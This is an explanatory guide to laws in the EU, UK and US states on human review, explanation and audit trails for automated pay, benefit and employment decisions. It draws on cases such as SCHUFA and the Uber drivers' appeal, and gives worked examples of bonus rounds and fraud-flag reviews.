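# Human review, explanation and audit trails for AI decisions about pay, benefits and employment

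## The duties and where they come from

Employers use software to recommend pay, run payroll, decide benefit claims, rank job applicants and flag people for dismissal. Laws in Europe and the United States, and the working rules of accountants and personnel managers, increasingly impose three duties on that use. The first is human review, which means a competent person must be able to overrule the software. The second is explanation, which means the person affected must be able to learn the reasons for the decision. The third is to keep an audit trail, a record good enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision later.

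An ordinary pay round involves all three duties. Suppose a firm buys a tool that reads performance ratings, time records and market salaries and proposes a raise for every employee. It proposes 3 percent for most of a payroll team but 1.5 percent for one clerk, because it counted her four months of parental leave as four months of low output. Her manager opens a screen listing forty names and proposed raises and clicks "approve" without changing any.

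Such a tool is an automated decision system, meaning software that turns personal data into a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a person. The firm that uses it on its workers or applicants is the employer, and the company that supplied it is the vendor. The EU's AI Act calls them the "deployer" and the "provider". This division causes problems early on, because the clerk will complain to her employer, but the vendor may be the only one who knows how the tool weighed her time records.

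In human review, a person examines a system's output and has the knowledge, evidence and authority to change it. The manager gave a sign-off, which is a recorded approval by a named person who is accountable for the decision. The two can look identical in a log. For the approval to count as a review, the manager would have needed to know about the leave, see that time records fed the score, and have the power and budget to enter 3 percent instead. Under those conditions, human review corrects errors before they reach anyone's pay slip.

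An explanation lets the clerk contest the result. The system's recommendation of 1.5 percent alone gives her nothing to dispute, but if she knows that low recorded output from March to June pulled the figure down, she can answer in one sentence.

The audit trail matters most when the dispute comes late. After six months, the vendor may have updated the tool and the firm may have overwritten the time records, and then nobody can show what the manager saw. The trail also helps detect discrimination, which is hard to see in a single file. Someone has to compare many stored decisions to find, for example, that people who took parental leave, most of them women, got smaller raises. Finally, the trail makes a particular person responsible by recording the manager's name with the approval. This last purpose is the easiest to meet, because an employer can collect a named approval for every raise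 without correcting any errors.

### Five bodies of rules

Data protection law is the oldest direct source of the duties. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. These are individual rights, so they depend on someone noticing a decision and objecting to it, and they do little to reveal patterns across a workforce.

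Duties under AI law start earlier, with the system itself. The EU AI Act requires vendors to design certain systems so that people can oversee them and the systems log their own operation. Employers must assign trained people to the oversight. Some American AI statutes work more like consumer protection law. Their duties begin with an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that denies, ends or reduces pay, a benefit, a job or another opportunity, or worsens its terms.

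Anti-discrimination law applies in largely the same way whether a person or a program made the decision. Liability depends on how different groups fared and whether the employer can justify the difference. The law seldom gives the worker a right to an explanation or a review, but an employer that cannot reconstruct its decisions will struggle to defend them.

Most wage and benefits law predates AI software. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to keep payroll records, and ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, requires plans to give written reasons for refusing a claim and a full and fair review on appeal. Newer rules in this field apply to algorithmic pay indirectly. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive entitles workers to learn how their pay compares with that of colleagues doing equal work, and an employer cannot easily explain the comparison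 if a vendor's model set the figures. Governments had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most did not, according to Mondaq's *Did Member States Meet The Deadline?* (2026).

Some duties come from financial controls and professional standards rather than employment law. Companies listed in the United States must assess their controls over financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and payroll is a large expense, so auditors look for evidence that someone with authority approved each pay change and that a different person entered it. Professional codes also give accountants and personnel managers a personal duty of care. These rules protect the accounts and only incidentally the employee, so a mistaken raise of 1.5 percent passes these controls if it was properly authorised and correctly paid.

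### The main regimes

The table shows the legal position on 5 December 2026. Each law has its own reliance threshold, which is how much a decision must rest on the system's output before the law applies. That threshold determines whether the law still covers the clerk's raise despite the manager's click.

| Regime | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No significant decision by solely automated means, with exceptions; human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since May 2018; amendments proposed |
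| AI Act, high-risk employment systems (EU) | Human oversight by competent people, automatic logs, notice to workers | Applies from 2 December 2027, formerly 2 August 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Human decision on dismissal, human review, information about automated systems | Due in national law on 2 December 2026; four of 27 states met the date |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Allows most solely automated decisions if people receive information, can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 |
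| Privacy regulations on automated decisions (California) | Notice before use, access to information about the decision, and an opt-out, which a human appeal can replace | Compliance date 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | Limits on use; notice and a description of the data after discipline or dismissal | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome, data correction, human review where commercially reasonable | Takes effect 1 January 2027; court order restricts enforcement |
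| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Disclosure to applicants and employees that automated technology plays a part in decisions about them | Law since 2026; starts in stages |
| HB 3773 (Illinois) | No use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment; notice of use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring and promotion tools; notice to candidates | City enforcement since July 2023 |

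### Europe's postponed and missing rules

The AI Act puts most employment uses in its high-risk category, which carries its strictest duties short of prohibition. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The legislators said that the technical standards for vendors were late, many national authorities were not yet in place, and starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date could justify.

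The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for oversight and logging, and the employer's own duties. The law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that obligations outside that chapter, such as most of the transparency requirements, kept their dates. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system a right to an explanation from the employer. The amendment did not delay it because it is in a later chapter, but the definition of "high-risk" on which it depends does not apply until December 2027. An employee who invoked Article 86 today would therefore probably find that it does not yet cover any system.

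Employers' general duty to make staff competent with AI is now only a duty to take supporting measures, with no required level of skill. The stricter competence and training duty for people who oversee high-risk systems survives in Article 26(2), as the employment law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out, but that article has been postponed.

A less noticed exemption for existing systems may matter more to employers than the new date. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold or put into service before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore keep selling a 2026 ranking tool in 2028 and beyond, and employers using it would have none of the Act's high-risk duties until it was substantially redesigned. Vendors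 who often rebuild their models will lose the exemption quickly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

The GDPR has continued to apply throughout, so Article 22 is the main EU-wide source of a right to human intervention for now. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22, in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote in the summer of 2026.

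The Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR for the estimated 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. The directive also forbids dismissal by algorithm and, in most cases, requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems.

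A directive, unlike a regulation, generally needs a national law before a worker can use it against a private company, and most governments have not passed one. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), published by EUobserver, reports that all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian summary of that report, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Lithuania seems to have made it only just in time, since Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement of 30 November, counted only the other three. The statement also reports that eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft.

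Around ten of the other countries had closed consultations or published plans by the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Eurofound, an EU research agency, records in its *Platform Work Database* that France and Slovenia had said beforehand that they would be late.

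Observers disagree about how much the delay matters. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for Brussels to weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, cited by Europinione, finds the delay neither surprising nor dramatic, particularly in countries with upcoming elections. She is more worried about what the laws will contain, and sees a serious risk that the Czech law will reduce protection in other sectors.

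Some national rules already apply more widely than the directive. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, a Spanish lawyer tells Parekh and Bell that the algorithmic transparency duty in Spain's Workers' Statute can bind any employer that uses algorithms or AI in employment decisions.

### The American states and the federal challenge

No US federal statute specifically imposes the three duties on automated employment decisions, so states have written their own laws, and the versions that pass tend to be weaker than those first proposed. Earlier drafts of California's SB 947, for example, would have given workers a copy of twelve months of the data behind a disciplinary, dismissal or "deactivation" decision, and a right to sue for damages, according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a legislative tracker. The law as passed lets employees request a description of the data, omits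 the word "deactivation", and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A collective agreement can waive the law's provisions if it does so explicitly.

In May 2026, Colorado passed SB 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 AI act before that act had taken effect. The new law covers systems that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The state's Department of Law adopted the implementing rules on 19 November. Under these rules, a company that declines to offer human review because it would be commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence (National Law Review, 2026). A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement (National Law Review, 2026).

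That order comes from *xAI v. Weiser*, a suit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. The order pauses enforcement during the litigation but leaves the statute in place. SB 26-189 still takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an employer that does nothing to prepare is relying on the outcome of the case.

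The Justice Department's part in the suit fits a wider federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the policy depends on courts or Congress to block these laws. So far, federal action appears to have changed the practical status of only one state or city law in the table, Colorado's, and no federal statute appears to have displaced any of them. The Illinois and New York City rules remain in force, and California's two dates have not changed.

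## Working out whether a tool is covered

An employer needs a list of the tools it uses before it can tell which of these laws apply to it. The list should include every program that contributes to a decision about a worker or applicant, whether or not anyone calls it AI. This includes payroll and time-recording systems, applicant-ranking software, benefit-claim checkers and dashboards that flag low performers.

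Some tools are easy to miss. If a recruiter pastes forty CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, no purchasing record will show it. The law firm guide *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) advises employers to look past approved software to the public AI platforms that staff use on their own. Older software can also be overlooked. Colorado's law defines its subject as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, and Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that this describes many programs employers used long before the current wave of AI. Systems run by outside firms also count. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, under the state's October draft rules, the company making the decision kept its duties when a third party operated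 the tool. A recruitment agency's ranking software therefore belongs on its client's list.

For each tool, the employer needs to record which decision it is used for, what form the output takes, who sees the output and when, and where the affected people live and work. Coverage then depends on the kind of decision and how much it relies on the output.

### The kind of decision

Most of the laws cover pay decisions, but not all do. California's privacy regulations list salary, hourly pay and bonuses among the "significant decisions" they govern, along with hiring, allocation of work, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, and the reliance thresholds in California's SB 947 apply to discipline and dismissal. GDPR Article 22 requires a legal or similarly significant effect instead of listing types of decision. A dismissal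 plainly has such an effect, but a small discretionary bonus may not.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies the term "consequential decision" to decisions about access to, selection for or compensation for employment, and separately to decisions about insurance, including the handling of claims. An employer's benefit decisions can therefore be covered as insurance decisions, while its pay decisions are covered as employment decisions. Mondaq notes, however, that organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are generally exempt. The employment must create, or be capable of creating, an employer-employee relationship, so decisions about independent contractors are not covered, as Littler observes.

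Coverage can also depend on the employer's size. California's privacy regulations apply only to businesses that pass one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives these as about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size exemption and also applies to nonprofits.

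### Decisions that rest "solely" on the output

Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest threshold. It applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, one click by a manager is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines still treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

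The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the bureau for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

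The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every loan application from people with poor scores.

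After this judgment, having a human at the end of the process no longer settles whether a tool is covered. The closest parallel in employment is a testing or background-check company that scores applicants and sends the scores to employers. If the employers nearly always follow the scores, the company may be making automated decisions itself. The judgment applies less clearly where an employer licenses software and runs it on its own staff, because one organisation then holds the output, makes the decision and answers for both. But the vendor may be the only one who knows the weights, which is close to the gap that concerned the Court. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so the judgment gives employers no safe acceptance rate.

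### California and New York City

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business crosses that line when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement, and the regulations define human involvement in three parts, which Zweifel-Keegan sets out:

1. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
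2. The reviewer must review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three parts of the test must hold. A manager who can change a raise but does not know that the tool scored time records fails the first part, and one who looks only at the proposed figures fails the second. If an employer meets the whole test, these regulations, including their notice and opt-out duties, do not apply to the tool. Businesses therefore have an equally strong incentive to pay for real review or to falsely claim that they do it.

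SB 947, the Californian law on discipline and dismissal, forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions, and attaches further duties where an employer "primarily relies" on one. The act does not define "primarily", which could mean that the output outweighed any other single factor or that it outweighed all the others together. An employer that dismisses a driver because of a safety score, two customer complaints and a supervisor's report could owe the further duties under the first reading but not the second.

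New York City addressed the same difficulty with a definition. Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, which the city's rules limit to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. This test is easier to apply than "primarily relies", but an employer can stay outside the law by stating that the score counted for no more than the interview.

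### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's threshold is much lower. Under SB 26-189, a tool's output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the act has no general exemption for human review. The firm also doubts that many outputs could be trivial, since an employer would have no reason to use a tool whose output was trivial.

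Under the statute, it is hard to prove what led a manager to choose one figure over another. The state's Department of Law addressed this with a presumption, and the main dispute during drafting was over how hard it should be to rebut. In August the department invited comments on two standards. Standard 1 would have counted any output with more than a trifling effect, even if other factors mattered more (The National Law Review, *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, 2026). The October draft adopted Standard 2, which the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) judged easier for employers to satisfy.

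That draft still presumed that a tool had influenced a decision whenever its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as the tool, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. Crenshaw asked the department to drop the consistency condition and make the quality of the human's review the test.

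The rules that the department adopted in November keep a presumption but seem to have dropped the condition that the decision match the tool's output, which makes the presumption wider. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the new Rule 6.2. Influence is presumed if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The trigger, as Staney quotes it, does not require the decision to match the output. Instead, an employer can use the fact that a decision was "not consistent with the ADMT output", among other evidence, to rebut the presumption.

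Suppose a tool proposes a bonus of $2,000 and the manager, having seen that figure, pays $3,000. No presumption arose under the October draft because the two figures did not match. Under the adopted wording it does arise, and the employer has to answer it with a record of the difference. Crenshaw's objection was fair up to a point, since agreement alone proves little about cause. The department responded by basing the presumption on the fact that the manager saw the output. An employer is better placed than an employee to show what else the manager considered.

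To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. It also matters whether that person had the time reasonably necessary, the authority to conduct a separate review and the relevant expertise. Staney describes a hiring example in Rule 6.3, in which a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. Colorado presumes that the score influenced the choice because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

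A tool can also influence a decision when nobody sees its scores. Barnes & Thornburg lists two further ways this can happen under the rules: using the output to filter, organise or narrow the information that the decision-maker considers, and using it to decide without meaningful human involvement. If a résumé screener removes 300 of 400 applicants, those 300 don't benefit from the hiring manager's careful interviews with the other 100.

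### Laws without a real reliance threshold

Other rules apply to almost any use of software in an employment decision. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover software that decides alone and software that only "facilitates human decision making" on hiring, promotion and other employment matters, according to the law firm Seyfarth. They confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to these tools, so an employer gains little from arguing that a person made the final choice. They do not ban the tools or require a review. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions about gig workers.

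The disclosure duty in Connecticut's SB 5 covers technology that plays a part in a decision. It can therefore apply even when a manager makes the decision, and a sign-off alone is unlikely to remove it. The act's definitions determine how small that part can be before the duty no longer applies, so employers should check them before leaving a tool off the list. Illinois's HB 3773 covers the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment, and sets no minimum degree of reliance.

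### The AI Act classifies by use

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the vendor states in its instructions and marketing, so coverage mostly does not depend on how a particular manager used a particular output. Point 4 of Annex III lists the high-risk employment uses. One group is recruitment or selection, including targeted job advertising, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The other is making decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, allocating tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance.

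An employer can change a tool's classification by using it for a different purpose. If a firm uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system and give it the heavier duties of that role.

Reliance comes back in through Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

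- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished appraisal
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents

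A vendor that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Most tools that propose pay, rank applicants or flag people for dismissal do this, so the exemption is of little use for them. It mainly helps supporting tools that translate, format or sort documents.

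### What the laws leave out

SB 26-189 has the most detailed list of exclusions, and most of them carry conditions. It excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or large language model. A salary spreadsheet that a manager studies before choosing raises is clearly excluded, but one that computes every raise by formula and goes straight to payroll probably is not.

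The exclusion for summarising tools is similar. It applies to a tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A tool loses the exclusion if it also produces a score or recommendation that materially influences the decision. For example, a program that lists applicants alphabetically is organising them, but it is ranking them if it puts the strongest first, even though the two lists may look alike to the recruiter.

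Routine scheduling and workflow management are excluded as low-stakes processes unless they materially influence matters such as pay or selection. Software that arranges an agreed set of shifts fits this exclusion. If it cuts an hourly worker from 35 hours to 20, the worker's pay falls, and the employer will find it hard to argue that the process is low-stakes.

Colorado also excludes general chatbots that nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, provided a usage policy forbids such use. A recruiter who pastes CVs into ChatGPT puts that exclusion at risk.

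There was some disagreement over whether simple cut-off rules are covered. Crenshaw wanted the department to confirm that fixed human criteria, such as an eligibility threshold, are not. The October draft treated a consistently applied cut-off only as a ground for rebutting the presumption. Under the AI Act, such a rule is usually not covered, because software that only executes rules written by people does not meet the Act's definition of AI. California's privacy regulations also exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless the business uses them to replace human decision-making.

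### One bonus round under every test

Suppose a company with employees in all these places buys a tool that predicts each person's contribution from performance data and proposes a bonus. For 400 employees, managers see each proposal before deciding, accept 384 and change 16. The company could instead require managers to enter their own figure before seeing the tool's. The table shows whether the tool is likely to be covered under each design.

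| Law | Managers see the proposal, then decide | Managers record their own figure first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Uncertain: depends on whether the managers' review was real | Probably outside where the manager's figure stands |
| California privacy regulations | Covered unless managers meet all three parts of the test | Probably outside if managers also meet the test when they revise a figure |
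| SB 947 (California) | Thresholds not engaged: no discipline or dismissal | Same |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Outside: no hiring or promotion | Same |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Presumed covered for all 400 | Still presumed covered if managers see the proposal before the decision is final, but easier to rebut |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| California civil rights regulations | Covered | Covered if the proposal can still change the figure |
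| HB 3773 (Illinois) | Covered | Covered |
| AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | High-risk | High-risk |

The 96 percent acceptance rate does not show whether managers checked the proposals, because they could have accepted the same 384 after checking every one of a good tool's proposals or after checking none. The 16 changes show that managers had the power to depart from the proposals, which helps establish authority under both the GDPR and the Californian test, but they do not show how managers treated the rest. A worker relying on SCHUFA would argue from the 96 percent rate that the company draws strongly on the tool. The company would reply that its own managers made the decisions, not an outside scorer. No clear rule yet settles which argument is right.

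In Colorado the company can use the 16 changed bonuses as rebuttal evidence. For the other 384, it has to show what else the managers looked at and how long they had. A log that records forty approvals in ten minutes will hurt the company more than having no log of times. Even if the tool is covered, the company does not owe all 400 employees the same things, because the disclosures Colorado requires later depend on an adverse outcome.

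Having the manager record a figure before seeing the tool's proposal produces better evidence, but that evidence can go against the employer. Suppose a manager enters $4,000 and the tool then proposes $3,000. If the manager keeps $4,000, the record supports the claim that the decision was independent. If the tool had also proposed $4,000, the record would address Crenshaw's worry by showing that the manager reached the same figure alone. But if the manager drops to $3,000 after seeing the proposal, the company has documented that the output changed the outcome, which is the second half of Colorado's statutory definition.

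According to The National Law Review, Standard 1 of the August draft expressly accepted a judgment recorded before the manager saw the output as evidence to rebut the presumption. Staney's account of the adopted list does not mention this separately, but entering a reasoned figure first would help to prove that the manager independently reviewed other information. The company could go further and withhold the proposals from everyone until the bonuses are final. Under the wording Staney quotes, the presumption would then not arise, because no one would have reviewed the output before or during the decision. It would arise if the personnel department later used the proposals to reopen individual awards.

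The tool now runs after a person has completed an assessment, which brings it closer to one of the four limited tasks that the AI Act can exempt from high-risk classification. It remains high-risk, however, because it still evaluates each employee's performance and therefore profiles them.

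## Setting up a human review that counts

Courts have examined human review most closely in cases where people lost work because software flagged them as suspicious. The leading judgment concerns Uber drivers.

### What Uber said its reviewers did

Uber uses software that searches trip data for signs of fraud. Drivers in Britain and Portugal lost their accounts after being flagged for fraud and sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. They argued that software had dismissed them, which would entitle them under the GDPR to learn how it had reached the decision. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud. It said employees on a specialised risk team then investigated under internal protocols and closed an account only if two of them agreed.

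The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023. Uber had not told the judges about the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and had not shown that their work really influenced the outcome. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, treated the dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 the district court held that Uber had still not properly explained two of the dismissals, which cost the company €584,000 in penalties.

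Uber lost because it described a review procedure but did not show what the two employees knew, read or did in these drivers' cases. An employer that wants its review to count therefore needs evidence about individual cases as well as a good written policy. The judgment does not rule out a panel of two.

Later decisions have followed the same approach. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the court also considered how much the score mattered, not just who formally made the decision. That month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to software that scored jobseekers for the public employment service. A lower court had thought it enough that counsellors made the final decision, but the higher court sent the case back for findings on how far the scores determined what the counsellors did. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary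 of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million, partly because riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention when its systems blocked their accounts.

These cases depended on how each review worked, so an employer whose reviewers reach their own view can still stay outside Article 22. Short suspensions may fall outside it too. In 2021 the district court held that Article 22 did not cover an automatic temporary block because the block had no lasting effect on the driver.

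Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive closes that second gap for platform workers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. In countries that have written the directive into law, a delivery app should not lock a courier out, even for a weekend, based on a fraud score alone.

### Who reviews, and what they know

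Article 10 does not specify which human decides. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft of August 2026, had the strictest rule on that point. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. Colorado's rules govern reviews that people request after an adverse outcome, but an employer can apply the same standard before a dismissal. Mondaq reports that the October draft also accepted outside reviewers if the contract kept the employer from influencing individual outcomes. The employer could still supervise the reviewer's administration and general performance.

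Colorado's statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations and principal factors. Crenshaw objected that the statute requires only training and authority, which overlooks these other requirements. The objection would be stronger if it were about the reviewer's independence, which the definition does not mention.

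Employers should check the exact wording on independence in the adopted text. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the adopted rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and become final twenty days after publication. xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the act, and the state cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

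California's SB 947 is much less strict. It requires the employer to "direct a human" to check the decision and lists no qualifications for that person. The owner of a small firm could apparently check a dismissal that she proposed herself.

The EU's AI Act requires both the vendor and the employer to help ensure that reviewers know enough to oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles are among those postponed to December 2027.

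Colorado's August draft gave more detail on training, requiring reviewers to learn about accurate and objective decision-making, the information the system considers, and the subject matter, well enough to recognise when more evidence would help. Much of this has to come from the vendor, so an employer should ask for it before signing the contract.

A reviewer of fraud flags most needs to know what share of the flags are false. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and 100 of them falsify records. Its tool catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest workers, which is 198 people. The reviewer then receives 288 flags, 69 percent of them false. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool clears 98 percent of honest workers, and a reviewer who had heard only that figure would start each file believing that the worker was probably guilty.

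### Which evidence, and when the reviewer sees the output

Colorado requires primary evidence, which is more specific than "all the relevant data" in the EU guidelines. In a dismissal, primary evidence means the original time sheet, the delivery photograph or the customer's own account, rather than the tool's summary of them.

The August draft also explained why checking that the software worked correctly may not be enough. In one of its examples, a property company's tool recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but its data omit that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the tool again would produce the same answer, so the reviewer has to look at the new evidence directly. Similarly, an attendance tool can work as designed and still count approved medical leave as unexplained absence, a mistake that only a person who opens the leave file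 will find.

None of these laws requires reviewers to form a view before they see the system's output, though Colorado's comes closest through its presumption of influence. Keeping the output from the reviewer is harder in dismissals than in bonus rounds, because the system's flag is usually the reason a dismissal file exists.

An employer can hide part of the AI system's output from the reviewer. One person receives the flag and sends the reviewer the underlying documents with a neutral question, such as whether the records for twelve deliveries in March are correct, but leaves out the score and the recommended penalty. Including a few unflagged files stops the reviewer from assuming that every file contains misconduct.

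Colorado is also the strictest on whether reviewers may use AI themselves. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in a requested review. SB 947 and the AI Act contain no similar ban. In the August draft, Colorado's ban applied to "ADMT", the act's term for an automated decision system. The October draft expressly let reviewers use the summarising and translating tools that the statute excludes from that term. Reviewers can therefore probably translate a witness statement by machine, although an employer should confirm that the adopted rules kept the exception. They cannot safely ask a chatbot whether the evidence justifies dismissal.

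### Authority, time and protection from pressure

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the fullest description of a reviewer's authority over the system. The reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. Colorado's definition concerns authority over the decision itself, which the reviewer must be able to approve, modify or override. A dismissal review needs both kinds of authority, because a personnel officer who can reject a fraud flag may still be unable to stop a dismissal that a regional director has already ordered.

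The design of the approval screen can weaken a reviewer's formal authority. If approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a long form and alerts a senior manager, reviewers will learn that approving is less trouble. Colorado's August draft addressed this by requiring a written justification whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output.

No regime sets a minimum time for human review. The strictest wording is the "time reasonably necessary" in Colorado's rebuttal test. In guidance put out for consultation in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave time pressure as one reason human intervention can become a formality.

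An employer can work out in advance how much time reviews will take. If a tool raises 60 flags a week and a proper check takes 45 minutes, reviews will take 45 hours a week, more than one full-time job. A supervisor with two hours a day for this can spend only ten minutes on each file. The employer should then raise the tool's threshold so that it produces fewer flags, or hire another reviewer. It should also make sure that no worker faces action because nobody reviewed their file by the deadline, since a backlog could otherwise lead to automatic dismissals.

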